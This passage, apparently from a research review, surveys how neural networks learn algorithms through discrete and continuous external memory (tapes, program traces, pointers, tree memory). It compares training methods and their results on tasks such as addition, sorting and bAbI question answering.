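Much of the trouble came from the learning rule. In *Improving Policy Gradient by Exploring Under-appreciated Rewards*, Nachum, Norouzi and Schuurmans (2016) tested plain REINFORCE on similar tape tasks, running each task 60 times with different training settings and random starts. It solved Copy in 85% of runs and a version of DuplicatedInput in 68%, but it never solved Reverse, RepeatCopy or addition.

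Their own method rewards the controller for successes to which it had assigned a low probability. The controller makes ten attempts at each problem, and each attempt receives an extra weight proportional to exp(R/τ)/p(a), where R is the reward, p(a) is the probability the controller assigned to the attempt, and τ is a constant. If two attempts earn the same reward but have probabilities of 1% and 0.01%, the rarer one gets a hundred times the extra weight. A rare success can therefore have a large effect on the controller before it is lost.

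With this change, 30% of runs solved addition, and all five runs with the best settings did. Training used numbers of up to 33 digits, and five of the 60 networks then added 2,000-digit numbers without error in the tests. These additions were in base 3, like the ones the tape machine failed at in 2015. The set-ups differ, and this controller had no memory tape, but the result suggests that the discrete commands did not make addition impossible; the harder part was finding the right commands once and then retaining them.

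The networks did not always find the intended algorithm. When searching a sorted list, they could have halved the range at each step, but none did so all the way through. The successful ones halved it a few times and then checked the remaining cells one by one.

Zaremba, Mikolov and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Simple Algorithms from Examples*, replaced REINFORCE with Q-learning. A Q-learning controller predicts, for each available command, the total reward that will follow if it acts as well as possible afterwards. It then usually issues the command with the highest prediction. After command a in situation s, training moves the prediction Q(s, a) towards

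R + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where R is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, the maximum covers all commands a′ available there, and γ is a discount on later rewards. Each correct output symbol earned 1, and the first mistake ended the attempt.

The controller read from an input tape or a two-dimensional input grid and wrote to an output tape. It again had no memory tape, so it had to store the carry in its own state when adding. Zaremba and colleagues modified standard Q-learning to rescale the predictions by the number of symbols still to write, rely more on actual rewards than on the network's own estimates, and penalise high predictions for wrong commands. The rescaling gives the learner a little extra information, because it depends on the length of the answer.

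| Task | Standard Q-learning, 100 digits | Improved Q-learning, 100 digits | Improved Q-learning, 1,000 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reverse (controller without memory) | 0% | 90% | 90% |
| Walk: follow an arrow across a grid and copy (controller without memory) | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Add two numbers | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| Add three numbers (extra curriculum) | 80% | 80% | 60% |
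| Multiply by one digit | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Each percentage is the share of ten training runs in which the controller answered all 50 test problems correctly. Three-number addition never worked without an extra curriculum that began with problems containing many zeros and no carries.

Controllers with more memory often performed worse. With standard Q-learning, a recurrent controller with 200 units learned to copy in 90% of runs, but one with 600 units did so in only 30%. In the Reverse task, a controller should move right until it reaches a marker and then turn back. LSTMs trained on sequences of up to ten symbols instead learned to predict the turn after about ten steps, and their predictions became uncertain on a sequence of 35. A simple feed-forward network avoided this mistake because it keeps no state between steps and so cannot count them. But it failed on all the arithmetic tasks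 because it couldn't store a carry, and no single controller solved every task.

Zaremba and colleagues also trained controllers on the correct moves, which removes the search problem. Accuracy still fell on long problems, much as it did with improved Q-learning, so they concluded that the controller was the bottleneck. This conclusion holds only when the search can find a solution, which standard Q-learning often failed to do.

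Accidental rewards also slowed learning. The median time to learn addition was 21 minutes in base 10 but 250 minutes in base 2, where a controller that reads the wrong cell still has about an even chance of writing the right digit and earning a reward. Rewards were rarer in base 10, but they more reliably indicated a correct move.

### Programs as subroutines

Reed and de Freitas (2015), in *Neural Programmer-Interpreters*, avoided the search by showing the network every correct command during training. Their Neural Programmer-Interpreter (NPI) works on a scratch pad with movable pointers and runs programs that can call other programs. The scratch pad is the interface as this report uses the term. The programs are part of the controller, because each is a vector learned in training and a single LSTM runs them all.

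At each step, the LSTM receives the current program's vector, the program's arguments and the values under the pointers. It outputs the probability that the current program is finished, a key that identifies the next program, and arguments for that next program. Ordinary software compares the key with the stored keys and starts the program whose key matches best. It saves the calling program's state on a stack and restores it when the called program ends.

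Selecting the best match is a discrete choice with no gradient. But the network is trained on execution traces, which are complete records of the correct program calls and arguments. Each line of a trace gives the correct next call, so training is ordinary supervised learning and does not need REINFORCE.

To add 96 and 125, the trained network runs a program called ADD, which calls ADD1 for each column. In the first column, 6 + 5 = 11, so ADD1 writes a 1 and calls CARRY. CARRY moves the carry pointer one cell left, writes a 1 there and moves back. ADD then calls LSHIFT, which moves all four pointers one column to the left. The second column gives 9 + 2 + 1 = 12, so ADD1 writes a 2 and calls CARRY again. In the third column, ADD1 adds the 1 and the carry and writes a 2, so the output row reads 221.

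Training on traces greatly reduced the number of examples needed. The NPI sorted lists of 20 digits almost perfectly after 8 training examples, while an ordinary LSTM that mapped input lists directly to sorted lists needed more than 250. After training on lists of up to 20 digits, the NPI could sort lists of up to about 60, while the LSTM failed beyond 25. The comparison favours the NPI because each trace contains many labelled steps rather than just the sorted list. On lists longer than about 60, the NPI's pointers swept the wrong number of times, so it hadn't learned to count reliably.

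An extra experiment on addition makes it less clear how much the interface contributed. The NPI trained on numbers of up to 20 digits and made no errors in tests on numbers of up to 3,000 digits. An ordinary LSTM did almost as well when Reed and de Freitas gave it matching digits in pairs, starting from the right, and let it write each output digit immediately. With twice as many examples, it worked up to just over 2,000 digits. Each step then needs only nearby information, as it does with the NPI's pointers, and much of the scratch pad's benefit may come from this.

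One Neural Programmer-Interpreter (NPI) learned 21 programs for addition, sorting and turning images of cars to a standard view. Reed and de Freitas then froze its shared LSTM and added two new program vectors to teach the NPI to find the largest number in a list. It performed the new task perfectly and kept its earlier skills.

### Recursion and a proof by finite tests

In *Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion*, Cai, Shin and Song (2017) kept the NPI's design and changed its training traces. In the original trace, ADD loops over the columns, and the LSTM's state carries over from one column to the next. In the new trace, ADD handles one column and then calls itself. Each call starts with the LSTM's state at zero, so the network has no record of how many columns it has added and can't learn to depend on the length of the training problems.

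For bubble sort, Cai and colleagues trained networks on 100 traces of sorting lists with at most two numbers. The version with loops sorted only 6.7% of lists with three numbers and none with eight. The recursive version sorted every test list, up to 90 numbers long. For quicksort, they trained on four traces of sorting lists with five numbers. The version with loops sorted 30% of lists with 20 numbers and none with 70, while the recursive version again made no errors. A version of bubble sort with only one of the three recursive calls did little better than the version with loops.

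Recursion also makes it possible to prove that a trained network works on inputs of any length. Each call begins from the same state, reads only a few values through the pointers and ends after a limited number of steps, so only finitely many situations can arise within a call. If the network gives the correct next command in all of them, every call is correct, and by induction so is a run of any length. Cai and colleagues checked these cases for networks trained on addition, topological sort (which puts each task after the ones it depends on), quicksort and a variant of bubble sort, and every network passed.

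This is much stronger evidence than a test on long examples, but it requires a correct program for comparison, pointers and a call stack that work without error, and a set of cases small enough to test. If the network had to read the digits from handwriting, there would be far too many cases.

### Learning from rewards and learning from traces

Training on traces requires a known algorithm, while training on a reward requires only a way to check the result. Xiao, Liao and Yuan (2018) trained one design both ways in *Improving the Universality and Learnability of Neural Programmer-Interpreters with Combinator Abstraction*. Their network learns a few templates, such as "do A, then B, then C" or "if the condition holds, do A and then B, otherwise do C". Other parts of the system supply the programs that A, B and C stand for, so the network chooses among only four options at each step.

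It easily learned four templates from 11 traces. When training with rewards, Xiao and colleagues attempted only the three simpler templates, and without a curriculum, 7% of 100 runs learned all three. Training on easier versions of the tasks before the full ones raised this to 49%, and adding extra practice on whatever the network currently did worst raised it to 91%. A recursive NPI given the same help never succeeded; it had to choose among eight programs and learn six new ones.

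Pierrot, Ligner and colleagues (2019) were the first to train an NPI effectively from rewards, in *Learning Compositional Neural Programs with Recursive Tree Search and Planning*. Their system, AlphaNPI, uses the tree search of AlphaZero, the program that taught itself to play Go. Before each command, it simulates many possible continuations and picks the most promising. The network then learns to imitate the search's choices. A program's reward is 1 if the final state passes a test, such as whether the list is in order, and 0 otherwise.

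After training on lists of two to four numbers, a recursive AlphaNPI using search sorted every test list of 100 numbers, matching the networks of Cai and colleagues. Without search, the network sorted 10% of those lists, whereas a network trained on traces needs no search. On the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, the network trained with two disks and solved the puzzle with twelve without search.

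AlphaNPI also needed a lot of human knowledge. Pierrot and colleagues specified which subprograms to learn, which could call which, and a test for each. When they removed this hierarchy and trained the network on lists of up to four numbers using only basic moves and swaps, it sorted 1% of lists with six, even with search. The search also has to return to earlier states to try other commands, which is easy with a list in memory but often impossible with an interface that changes the outside world.

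A few traces can be enough for reinforcement learning to succeed. Dietz and Klakow (2021), in *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning with discrete interfaces to learn the Dyck Language*, trained a small network to complete strings of brackets, such as writing "} ]" after "[ {". The network could store symbols in a discrete memory and remove them from either end, and it learned which commands to choose through REINFORCE. Like the tape machine of 2015, it found a solution quickly or not at all. When training started from random weights, the network settled on shortcuts that worked for short strings. Starting with very easy problems hurt training, because the network could solve them without the memory.

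Dietz and Klakow then trained the network briefly on traces of a correct strategy and added noise to its weights until it could no longer solve even short strings reliably. From this starting point, reward training taught the network to master strings of length 10 and then 100, and it was still improving at length 1,000 when the experiment ended. It made some mistakes after each jump and needed more training to correct them, so this is only partly length generalisation. Dietz and Klakow published no success rates and judged the networks by inspecting their commands, which makes the size of the effect hard to assess. But the traces had left the network with a bias towards useful commands, which REINFORCE could then reward. Reward training of language models has a similar advantage because it starts from a network already trained on a great deal of text and code.

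## Discrete and continuous memory compared in small networks

In *Dynamic Neural Turing Machine with Soft and Hard Addressing Schemes* (2016, revised 2017), Gulcehre, Chandar and colleagues compared continuous and discrete memory in the same model. They trained their dynamic neural Turing machine (D-NTM) on the same tasks with soft (continuous) and hard (discrete) addressing of the same memory. None of the experiments with tapes and subroutines compared the two within one controller, so they cannot show what discreteness itself contributes.

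### One memory with two kinds of addressing

Each memory cell in the D-NTM holds an address vector and a content vector. Training adjusts the address vectors, but they stay fixed while the network works on a problem. The content vectors start at zero for every problem and change only when the controller writes to them. To find a cell, the controller produces a key, scores every cell by how well its address and content match the key, and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. Because the D-NTM learns its addresses, it can move directly between cells that aren't neighbours, unlike a tape head.

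The continuous version uses soft addressing in both training and testing. During training, the discrete version samples one cell according to the weights, and REINFORCE adjusts the probabilities. During testing, it always takes the cell with the highest weight. Sampling lets the controller try cells that currently have low weights, but after training it would only add random mistakes.

Gulcehre and colleagues also tried a schedule that moves from soft to hard addressing. For each batch of training examples, the network uses soft addressing with probability 1/√(1 + n) and hard addressing otherwise, where n rises at regular intervals during training. This probability starts at 100%, falls to 50% when n is 3, and reaches 10% when n is 99. The controller can therefore learn from gradients what to store and where to find it before it has to rely on single cells.

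### Results on question answering

The main test was bAbI, a set of 20 question-answering tasks from *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (2015). Software generates short stories with a vocabulary of about 150 words, and each task tests one skill. In task 2, for example, a story says that John picked up the football and is in the playground, and the network has to answer where the football is. The table gives the mean error over the 20 tasks. A network with three read steps can read its memory three times before it moves on.

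| Controller | Continuous | Discrete | Discrete with schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, one read step | 29.51% | 27.93% | not reported |
| Recurrent, three read steps | 24.24% | 21.79% | not reported |
| Feedforward | 12.81% | 68.30% | 37.79% |

Discrete addressing did slightly better than continuous addressing with a recurrent controller, but much worse with a feedforward one. The best network used continuous addressing. With the feedforward controller, the schedule closed more than half of the gap, but the error with discrete addressing was still about three times as high as with continuous addressing.

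The reversal probably occurs because only the recurrent controller has a memory of its own. It carries information from sentence to sentence in its internal state, so it can answer some questions even if its reads from external memory are useless. A feedforward controller can get information about earlier sentences only through those reads. Early in training, a sampled read rarely returns the right fact, so REINFORCE has few successes to learn from. Three of the same researchers, Gulcehre, Chandar and Bengio (2017), observed in *Memory Augmented Neural Networks with Wormhole Connections* that a similar network trained with REINFORCE tended to underuse its external memory, because the controller could reduce its errors with its internal state alone. The narrow discrete wins may therefore partly reflect how well the recurrent controllers could answer without external memory.

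### Whether the discrete gain came from sharp retrieval

Gulcehre and colleagues suggested that some tasks need sharp retrieval, in which the network recovers one stored fact without mixing in others. The gains were most notable in task 8, which asks for lists such as the objects a person is carrying, and task 11, which requires working out whom a pronoun refers to. The table compares these tasks with the two that require combining facts from longer stories. The story lengths come from *What's my model inside of?* (2024), and the other figures are error rates.

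| Task | Sentences per story | Recurrent, one read: continuous / discrete | Recurrent, three reads: continuous / discrete | Feedforward, continuous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2: two supporting facts | 15.5 | 58.54% / 56.04% | 46.66% / 62.29% | 27.50% |
| 3: three supporting facts | 51.9 | 74.58% / 72.08% | 47.08% / 41.45% | 71.25% |
| 8: lists | 8.8 | 12.58% / 18.46% | 11.02% / 0.74% | 1.70% |
| 11: pronouns | 6.0 | 31.45% / 4.16% | 30.62% / 16.87% | 0.00% |

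With one read step, task 11 accounts for 87% of the discrete network's gain. Without that task, the mean error is 29.2% for the discrete network and 29.4% for the continuous one. The discrete network did worse on task 8. With three read steps, tasks 8 and 11 account for about half of the gain, and the discrete network did better on 12 tasks and worse on six. When Gulcehre and colleagues repeated the comparison with a simpler, bag-of-words representation of each sentence, the gain on task 8 disappeared.

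The largest gains from discrete reads came from stories of six to nine sentences, although sharp retrieval should matter most when there are many facts to confuse. The softmax function converts scores into weights. If the right cell scores 5 higher than every other cell, softmax gives it a weight of e⁵/(e⁵ + n − 1) in a memory of n cells, which is 94% with ten cells, 60% with a hundred and 13% with a thousand. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that attention in transformers disperses in this way as the number of items grows. Discrete reads should therefore help most on tasks 2 and 3, but with three read steps the discrete network did nearly 16 points worse on task 2.

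The feedforward results are stronger evidence against the explanation. With soft addressing, the feedforward network made no errors on task 11 and answered 98.3% of the questions in task 8 correctly, so soft reads can be precise enough for both tasks. The recurrent networks with soft addressing failed to learn a solution that was available to them.

The continuous D-NTM also learned associative recall, in which the network stores several items and has to return the one that belongs with a cue. The discrete version failed, although the task seems ideal for a discrete read and both versions learned to copy sequences. The continuous version was also more accurate at recognising handwritten digits from pixels that arrived one at a time in a scrambled order (92.3% against 89.6%). On a test of whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, the D-NTM did slightly better than an LSTM and an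 ordinary Neural Turing Machine, but Gulcehre and colleagues did not compare its two kinds of addressing there.

They cited image captioning as a precedent. *Show, Attend and Tell* (2015) describes two versions of a captioning network, one with soft attention trained by backpropagation and one with hard attention trained by REINFORCE. The hard version scored higher on BLEU-4 (25.0 against 24.3), which measures how many four-word sequences a caption shares with human captions, but lower on another measure, METEOR. When *Bayesian Attention Modules* (2020) repeated the comparison with a newer implementation, soft attention scored 32.2 on BLEU-4 and hard attention scored 26.5. That paper attributes hard attention's low score to noisy gradients.

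### How much of the difference could be chance

Gulcehre and colleagues reported neither repeated runs nor variances for their own networks, but results from Rae and colleagues allow a rough estimate of the variation between runs. They trained an ordinary Neural Turing Machine on bAbI 15 times and got a mean error of 26.6%, with a spread of 3.7 points between runs. If that spread is a standard deviation, the difference between two single runs of the same network has a standard deviation of about 5.2 points. With recurrent controllers, discrete memory improved on continuous memory by only 1.6 and 2.5 points.

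Individual tasks varied even more, with a spread of 5.9 points on task 8 and 9.4 on task 11. By this measure, chance could easily have produced the gains on both tasks with three read steps. The 27-point gain on task 11 with one read step is harder to attribute to chance, but it is the largest of 20 differences, and a large difference is more likely to arise by chance among 20 than in a single comparison. This measure is imperfect because Rae and colleagues trained one network on all 20 tasks together and used a different design. Still, it gives no reason to think that the recurrent results establish an advantage for discrete addressing. The 55-point gap between the feedforward networks is far too large to be noise of this kind.

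### Writing mattered more than reading

Two networks that store every fact unaltered, and so do not learn to write, had far lower error than any D-NTM. Gulcehre and colleagues list mean errors of 4.24% for an end-to-end memory network and 2.81% for a dynamic memory network. The end-to-end network, which reads its memory softly, had an error more than 17 points below that of the best discrete D-NTM with a recurrent controller, whereas the choice between soft and hard addressing changed the error by less than three points.

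Better rules for writing to memory also helped the networks that write. Rae and colleagues built a continuous design that writes either to cells it has just read or to the cell it has used least. Its mean error over 15 runs was 8.7%, compared with 26.6% for the Neural Turing Machine. They believe the older machine did poorly because it had no effective way to allocate memory. *Improving Differentiable Neural Computers Through Memory Masking, De-allocation, and Link Distribution Sharpness* (2019) reports a similar pattern in a successor to the Neural Turing Machine. Its best version on bAbI reduced the mean error by 43% by matching keys better and erasing old cells properly. Adding a mechanism that sharpens the links between successive memories raised the error by 1.5 points.

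Discreteness could still help with writing to memory. Gulcehre, Chandar and Bengio argue that soft writes are especially harmful early in training, when the weights are spread over many cells. A write spread evenly over 50 cells replaces 2% of each. After 100 such writes, each cell retains 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 13%, of its original contents, mixed with everything the controller wrote later. 100 hard writes, each replacing one random cell, also preserve 13% on average, but as six or seven intact cells, which a controller can use more easily than faint traces of all 50.

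They also showed how a read can help gradients reach distant events. In a recurrent network, a gradient passes back through every step and may shrink each time. If it shrinks by 10% per step, about 0.003% is left after 100 steps. When the controller reads a cell, the gradient can jump to the step at which it wrote that cell. They proved that the gradient then need not vanish with distance if the memory has a cell for every step and the controller already reads the right one. A soft read creates the same shortcut, but the right cell's weight scales the gradient, so a diffuse read weakens it. The theorem therefore supports precise reading, but it assumes that the network has already learned where to read, which is the hardest part of the problem.

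### Training with soft reads and switching to hard ones

If soft addressing is easier to train and hard addressing takes less computation to use, a network could be trained with soft addressing and switched to hard addressing at test. Gulcehre and colleagues tried this with their feedforward D-NTM, and the switch raised its error from 12.81% to 57.21%. That was still lower than the 68.30% error of the network trained with hard addressing throughout, but higher than the 37.79% from the gradual schedule.

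In *Neural Random-Access Machines*, Kurach, Andrychowicz and Sutskever (2015) had more success on some tasks. Their controller works with pointers, which are numbers that indicate memory cells. During training, each pointer is a probability distribution over all the cells, with, for example, 99% on cell 6 and the rest spread over the others. After training, they replaced each of the controller's distributions with its most probable option. They expected this to work because pointers spread over many cells would usually lead to uncertain answers, which training penalises.

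On six of the ten tasks, including copying, reversing and swapping elements, the hard version gave the same outputs as the soft one. On the other four, including searching a linked list and merging two sorted arrays, its error was 70% or more, although the soft version's training error was at most 1%. The solutions learned for those four tasks depended on the blends. Kurach and colleagues suggested penalizing uncertain pointers late in training but did not test this.

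Their results also show that training can be hard even with gradients. On the harder tasks, only about 11% of runs reached zero error even with the best settings, and the error sometimes jumped from a few percent to 70% within one pass of training. Without added noise in the gradients, only about 1% of runs succeeded.

### Approximate gradients for discrete choices

REINFORCE learns only from the rewards of the commands that it tries. A later technique, the Gumbel-softmax, provides an approximate gradient for the choice itself. *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (2016) describes how it smooths an exact sampling procedure. To choose a cell according to the probabilities π₁, …, πₙ, the exact procedure is:

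1. Draw a random number u between 0 and 1 for each cell and compute g = −log(−log u).
2. Add g to log π for each cell.
3. Choose the cell with the largest total.

The Gumbel-softmax replaces the third step with a softmax of the totals divided by a temperature τ. In the earlier example, three cells hold 10, 20 and 90, with probabilities of 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05. If the random terms are 0.5, 0.2 and 1.0, the weights at τ = 1 are 0.06, 0.83 and 0.10, and the read returns 26.6. At τ = 0.1, nearly all the weight is on the middle cell, and the read returns almost exactly 20. A low temperature therefore gives nearly discrete reads but makes the gradients less stable.

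With the straight-through method, the network makes a fully discrete read of one sampled cell, but computes gradients as if it had read the soft average. This biases the gradient, but it is usually much less noisy than the one from REINFORCE.

Gulcehre, Chandar and Bengio compared the two training methods on TARDIS, a network that fills its memory cells in order and then always overwrites the cell it has just read, so it only has to learn where to read. They helped REINFORCE in the language tasks by rewarding the network for predictions based on the chosen cell alone.

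| Task | LSTM without the memory | TARDIS with REINFORCE | TARDIS with Gumbel-softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise 5 digits from pen strokes (error) | 3.00% | 2.09% | 1.89% |
| Recognise 15 digits from pen strokes (error) | 8.81% | 3.67% | 3.09% |
| Sentence inference (accuracy) | 81.7% | 82.4% | 84.3% |
| Predict the next character (bits per character, lower is better) | 1.28 | 1.26 | 1.25 |

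The Gumbel-softmax was better on every task in the table and learned the pen-stroke task faster. The differences are small, and the paper again reports no variances. Both versions learned associative recall, which the discrete D-NTM had failed to learn. Hard addressing therefore does not in itself prevent a network from learning the task, and the simpler rule for writing may explain why TARDIS succeeded. The researchers did not train a continuous version of TARDIS, so the results compare two ways of training a discrete memory but do not show whether it is better than a continuous one.

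### Reading a few cells

Rae and colleagues designed a sparse memory that averages the few cells that best match a key, instead of using one cell or all of them. They compared it with their dense design, which is very similar but uses all the cells. Over 30 runs per task, the sparse network learned to copy about as quickly as the dense one, and it learned associative recall and priority sorting faster. Whether it read 4, 8 or 16 cells made no significant difference.

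On bAbI, the sparse network had a mean error of 11.5% over 15 runs, compared with 8.7% for the dense one. The spread between runs was about six points for each, so the 2.8-point difference could be due to chance. The best sparse run had an error of 4.1%, and the best dense run 3.3%. These comparisons are more informative than those with the D-NTM because the runs were repeated, and they show little or no loss of accuracy from ignoring most of the memory.

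*Transformers Learn Faster with Semantic Focus* (2025), a later analysis of transformers, gives a possible reason for the faster learning. Keeping only the highest-scoring items can greatly narrow the range of their scores. The attention weights then change less when the input changes slightly, which makes training more stable. This benefit requires the selection to depend on the input, but not to be a single discrete choice.

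Training the Neural Turing Machine on a 100-step sequence with 64,000 cells took 29 gigabytes of working memory, because the computer had to keep a copy of all the cells for every step. The sparse network needed 7.8 megabytes beyond its initial set-up, because it recorded only the few cells that changed at each step and undid those changes in reverse order when it computed the gradients. With a million cells, it was also more than 100 times faster even when it compared the key with every cell, so the search index accounts for only part of its speed.

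### Finding a cell through a tree

*Learning Efficient Algorithms with Hierarchical Attentive Memory*, by Andrychowicz and Kurach, presents a fully discrete alternative in which the memory cells are the leaves of a tree. Each branching point holds a learned summary of the cells below it. The controller starts at the top and decides at each branching point whether to go left or right. It samples these decisions during training, with REINFORCE adjusting their probabilities, and takes the more probable direction at test time. After changing a cell, it updates only the summaries on the path back to the top. Reaching one of 32 cells takes five decisions, and one of a million takes 20.

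After training with up to 32 cells, the network made errors on at most 0.12% of sequences in each of five tasks: reversing, searching, merging, sorting and adding. An LSTM with ordinary soft attention made errors on 16% of sequences when merging and 25% when sorting. The tree itself may explain much of this difference, since it suits tasks that require finding the smallest item in a range.

Andrychowicz and Kurach therefore built a soft version of the same tree, which reads every leaf and weights each by the probability that the discrete version would reach it. They found the soft version slightly easier to train, but it worked less well with memories larger than those in training, and each step took time proportional to the number of cells. They gave no figures for its accuracy.

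The soft tree might read less precisely from a larger memory because the probabilities of the turns multiply. If each correct turn has a probability of 95%, the correct leaf gets a weight of 0.95⁵, or 77%, among 32 leaves, but only 0.95²⁰, or 36%, among a million. The hard version still reaches the correct leaf every time at test, because it only needs each correct turn to have a probability above 50%. This is the clearest case in these studies of a discrete choice making a read more precise, but it depends on the controller having already learned which way to turn.

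### Precision, ease of training and cost

Hard reads avoid the blur of averaging memory cells, but the D-NTM results don't show that this blur limited accuracy. With a feedforward controller, soft addressing had an error of 1.70% on task 8 and 0% on task 11, the two tasks that were supposed to need sharp reads. Changes to writing also had larger effects than changes to reading. Discrete choices are more likely to improve precision in large memories, where small errors in the weights add up.

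Continuous memory was generally easier to train than discrete memory, and the difference was largest with the feedforward D-NTM. The schedule, the Gumbel-softmax and the simpler writing rule of TARDIS all made discrete memory easier to train, so part of the gap came from the training method. But the schedule and the Gumbel-softmax need access to the whole memory, because calculating how a small change in the weights would affect a soft read requires the contents of the other cells. Those contents are easy to get from a matrix inside the network, but a search engine returns results only for the query it receives. With such an interface, the network would have to send every alternative query or learn from rewards or examples.

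The best argument for discrete access is that it can reduce computation, but only if the design avoids processing every cell. The discrete D-NTM still scores every cell before it chooses one. The tree avoids this by following a short path, and the pointers of Kurach and colleagues name a cell directly. Their soft read takes time proportional to the square of the number of cells, because each cell also holds a distribution over all possible values, while their hard read takes constant time. But the sparse memory of Rae and colleagues achieved most of the same reduction in computation while averaging several cells and training with ordinary gradients.

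## Tests on problems longer than those in training

A network that has learned a general procedure should stay accurate as problems get longer. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, studied whether an external memory helps networks do this. They trained 20,910 small models on 15 tasks with sequences of at most 40 symbols, then tested them on sequences of 41 to 500.

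### Tasks grouped by the memory they require

The Chomsky hierarchy, which the linguist Noam Chomsky proposed in 1956, ranks formal languages by the simplest kind of machine that can recognise them. Delétang and colleagues used it to sort their tasks into three groups:

- Regular tasks need only a finite automaton. Checking whether a string contains an even number of b's takes two states, however long the string is.
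- Context-free tasks also need a stack, a memory in which only the newest item is accessible. To reverse a string, a machine can push each symbol onto the stack and then take the symbols off again.
- Context-sensitive tasks need a tape on which every cell is accessible. Writing a string out twice is one example, because a single stack returns the symbols in the wrong order.

The training examples gave the networks inputs and correct outputs, but no intermediate steps. The table gives the share of output symbols that the best training run got right, averaged over the test lengths. Guessing scores 20% on the sorting task and 50% on the others.

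| Task | Group | Recurrent | LSTM | Transformer | Recurrent with stack | Recurrent with tape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of b's | Regular | 100% | 100% | 52.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Reverse a string | Context-free | 62.0% | 60.9% | 62.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Write a string twice | Context-sensitive | 50.3% | 57.6% | 52.8% | 52.8% | 100% |
| Add binary numbers | Context-sensitive | 50.3% | 55.5% | 54.3% | 52.7% | 100% |
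| Multiply binary numbers | Context-sensitive | 50.0% | 53.1% | 52.2% | 52.7% | 58.5% |
| Sort five kinds of symbol | Context-sensitive | 27.9% | 99.3% | 91.9% | 78.1% | 70.7% |

Delétang and colleagues counted a score of 90% or more as success. Apart from sorting, only networks with a stack or a tape succeeded on any task above the regular group. Sorting is an exception because a network can do it by counting how often each of the five symbols occurs. No design succeeded on multiplication or two other tasks.

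These stacks and tapes were continuous memories. At each step the controller gave weights to pushing, popping and leaving the stack alone, and the new stack was the weighted average of the three results. Each cell held eight real numbers. Ordinary gradient descent could therefore train the whole system, so the results are not evidence for discrete commands. They do show that the structure of the memory matters, because the same controller could write a string twice with a tape but not with a stack. The tape also had two commands that jumped by exactly the length of the input, which made it easy to return to the start of a string.

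Discrete commands might still have helped on very long sequences. On some tasks accuracy fell slightly as sequences grew, and Delétang and colleagues suggest that small numerical errors were accumulating. If each step keeps 99.9% of a stored value in place, 96% of it remains after 40 steps but only 61% after 500. A discrete command avoids this gradual loss because it moves a value completely or not at all. Delétang and colleagues did not train a discrete version for comparison, so their results don't measure how much the loss reduced accuracy.

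### From five digits to a thousand

Malach and colleagues' experiments do use discrete commands. They had proved that a model with fixed memory needs repeated tool calls to produce ever longer answers, and they then tested whether gradient descent can teach a model to make those calls. An external memory holds the problem and everything the model has written so far. The model can create a pointer, move it one token left or right, and read the token under it.

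As with the Neural Programmer-Interpreter, the training traces spelled out the algorithm. For the problem 47 + 25 =, a trace runs roughly as follows:

1. The model moves one pointer right until it reads the plus sign and another until it reads the equals sign. It then steps both back, onto the 7 and the 5.
2. It reads 7 and 5, writes the digit 2 and the carry 1 as notes, and moves both pointers left.
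3. It reads 4 and 2, adds the carry, writes the digit 7 and the carry 0, and moves both pointers left again.
4. Neither pointer is on a digit now, so the model writes a marker that opens the answer.
5. It moves the second pointer right to that marker, then back through its own notes. It skips the carries and outputs 7, then 2.

However long the numbers are, the model never has to remember more than two digits, a carry and its place in the routine.

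Malach and colleagues trained a Mamba model with about 130 million parameters to add numbers of up to five digits. It added 1,000-digit numbers without error, and so did an LSTM. To count as correct, a model's output had to match both the full correct trace and the answer. Transformers trained on the same traces failed on longer numbers. The results come from the better of two random starts, after a search over training settings.

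### What the pointers contributed

To find out how much the interface mattered, Malach and colleagues retrained Mamba on 5-digit addition in four other ways:

| Training | Up to 5 digits | Longer numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Write the answer directly | Perfect | Little or no success |
| Write the answer directly, last digit first | Perfect | Little or no success |
| Call a calculator once | Perfect | Little or no success |
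| Write the full trace, including the tool's replies | Poor | Not applicable |

The full trace without the tool is the most informative comparison because it contains the same algorithm in the same steps, but the model has to produce each digit that the pointer would have read. Mamba couldn't do this reliably even for five digits, so the written algorithm was not enough without the interface.

The model also failed on long numbers when it used the calculator, even though the calculator can do the whole addition. The model has to copy both numbers into the call and then copy the result into the answer, and mistakes in copying can make the answer wrong. The pointers do far less of the addition than the calculator, but they let the model add one digit at a time.

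### Multiplication, logic and the Tower of Hanoi

Malach and colleagues ran similar experiments on other tasks. In multiplication, only the first number got longer, while the second had one or two digits. In logic graphs, the model had to work out the value of a variable defined through a chain of "and" and "or" statements. Its tool was a search command that returned every line containing a given name. The table gives the largest problem size at which each model was right more than 5% of the time, and its accuracy at that size. Training problems went up to 10 digits, 10 graph nodes and 8 disks.

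| Model | Times one digit | Times two digits | Logic graph | Tower of Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 1,000 digits (100%) | 1,000 digits (100%) | 1,000 nodes (98%) | 12 disks (49%) |
| LSTM | 500 digits (100%) | 100 digits (100%) | 1,000 nodes (100%) | 8 disks (100%) |
| Pythia, a transformer | 20 digits (79%) | 14 digits (12%) | 1,000 nodes (5%) | 8 disks (100%) |
| Transformer with a 512-token attention window | 13 digits (25%) | 20 digits (33%) | 500 nodes (9%) | 8 disks (100%) |

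The Tower of Hanoi result is the best of ten random starts for Mamba. Pythia also had ten, but the other models had only three. A puzzle with n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 12 disks take 4,095 moves, and the full trace is more than 385,000 tokens. A single wrong token counts as failure. Mamba got at least 99.75% of the tokens right with 12 disks in every run, but that still allows about 960 mistakes per puzzle. If mistakes are independent, solving 49% of the puzzles requires an error rate of about two per million tokens. A model can therefore learn nearly all of a procedure and still fail at long problems because of rare mistakes.

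The choice of algorithm in the traces also mattered. The 12-disk result came from a method that alternates between moving the smallest disk and making the only other legal move. When Malach and colleagues trained Mamba on the standard recursive solution with up to seven disks, it generalized only to eight.

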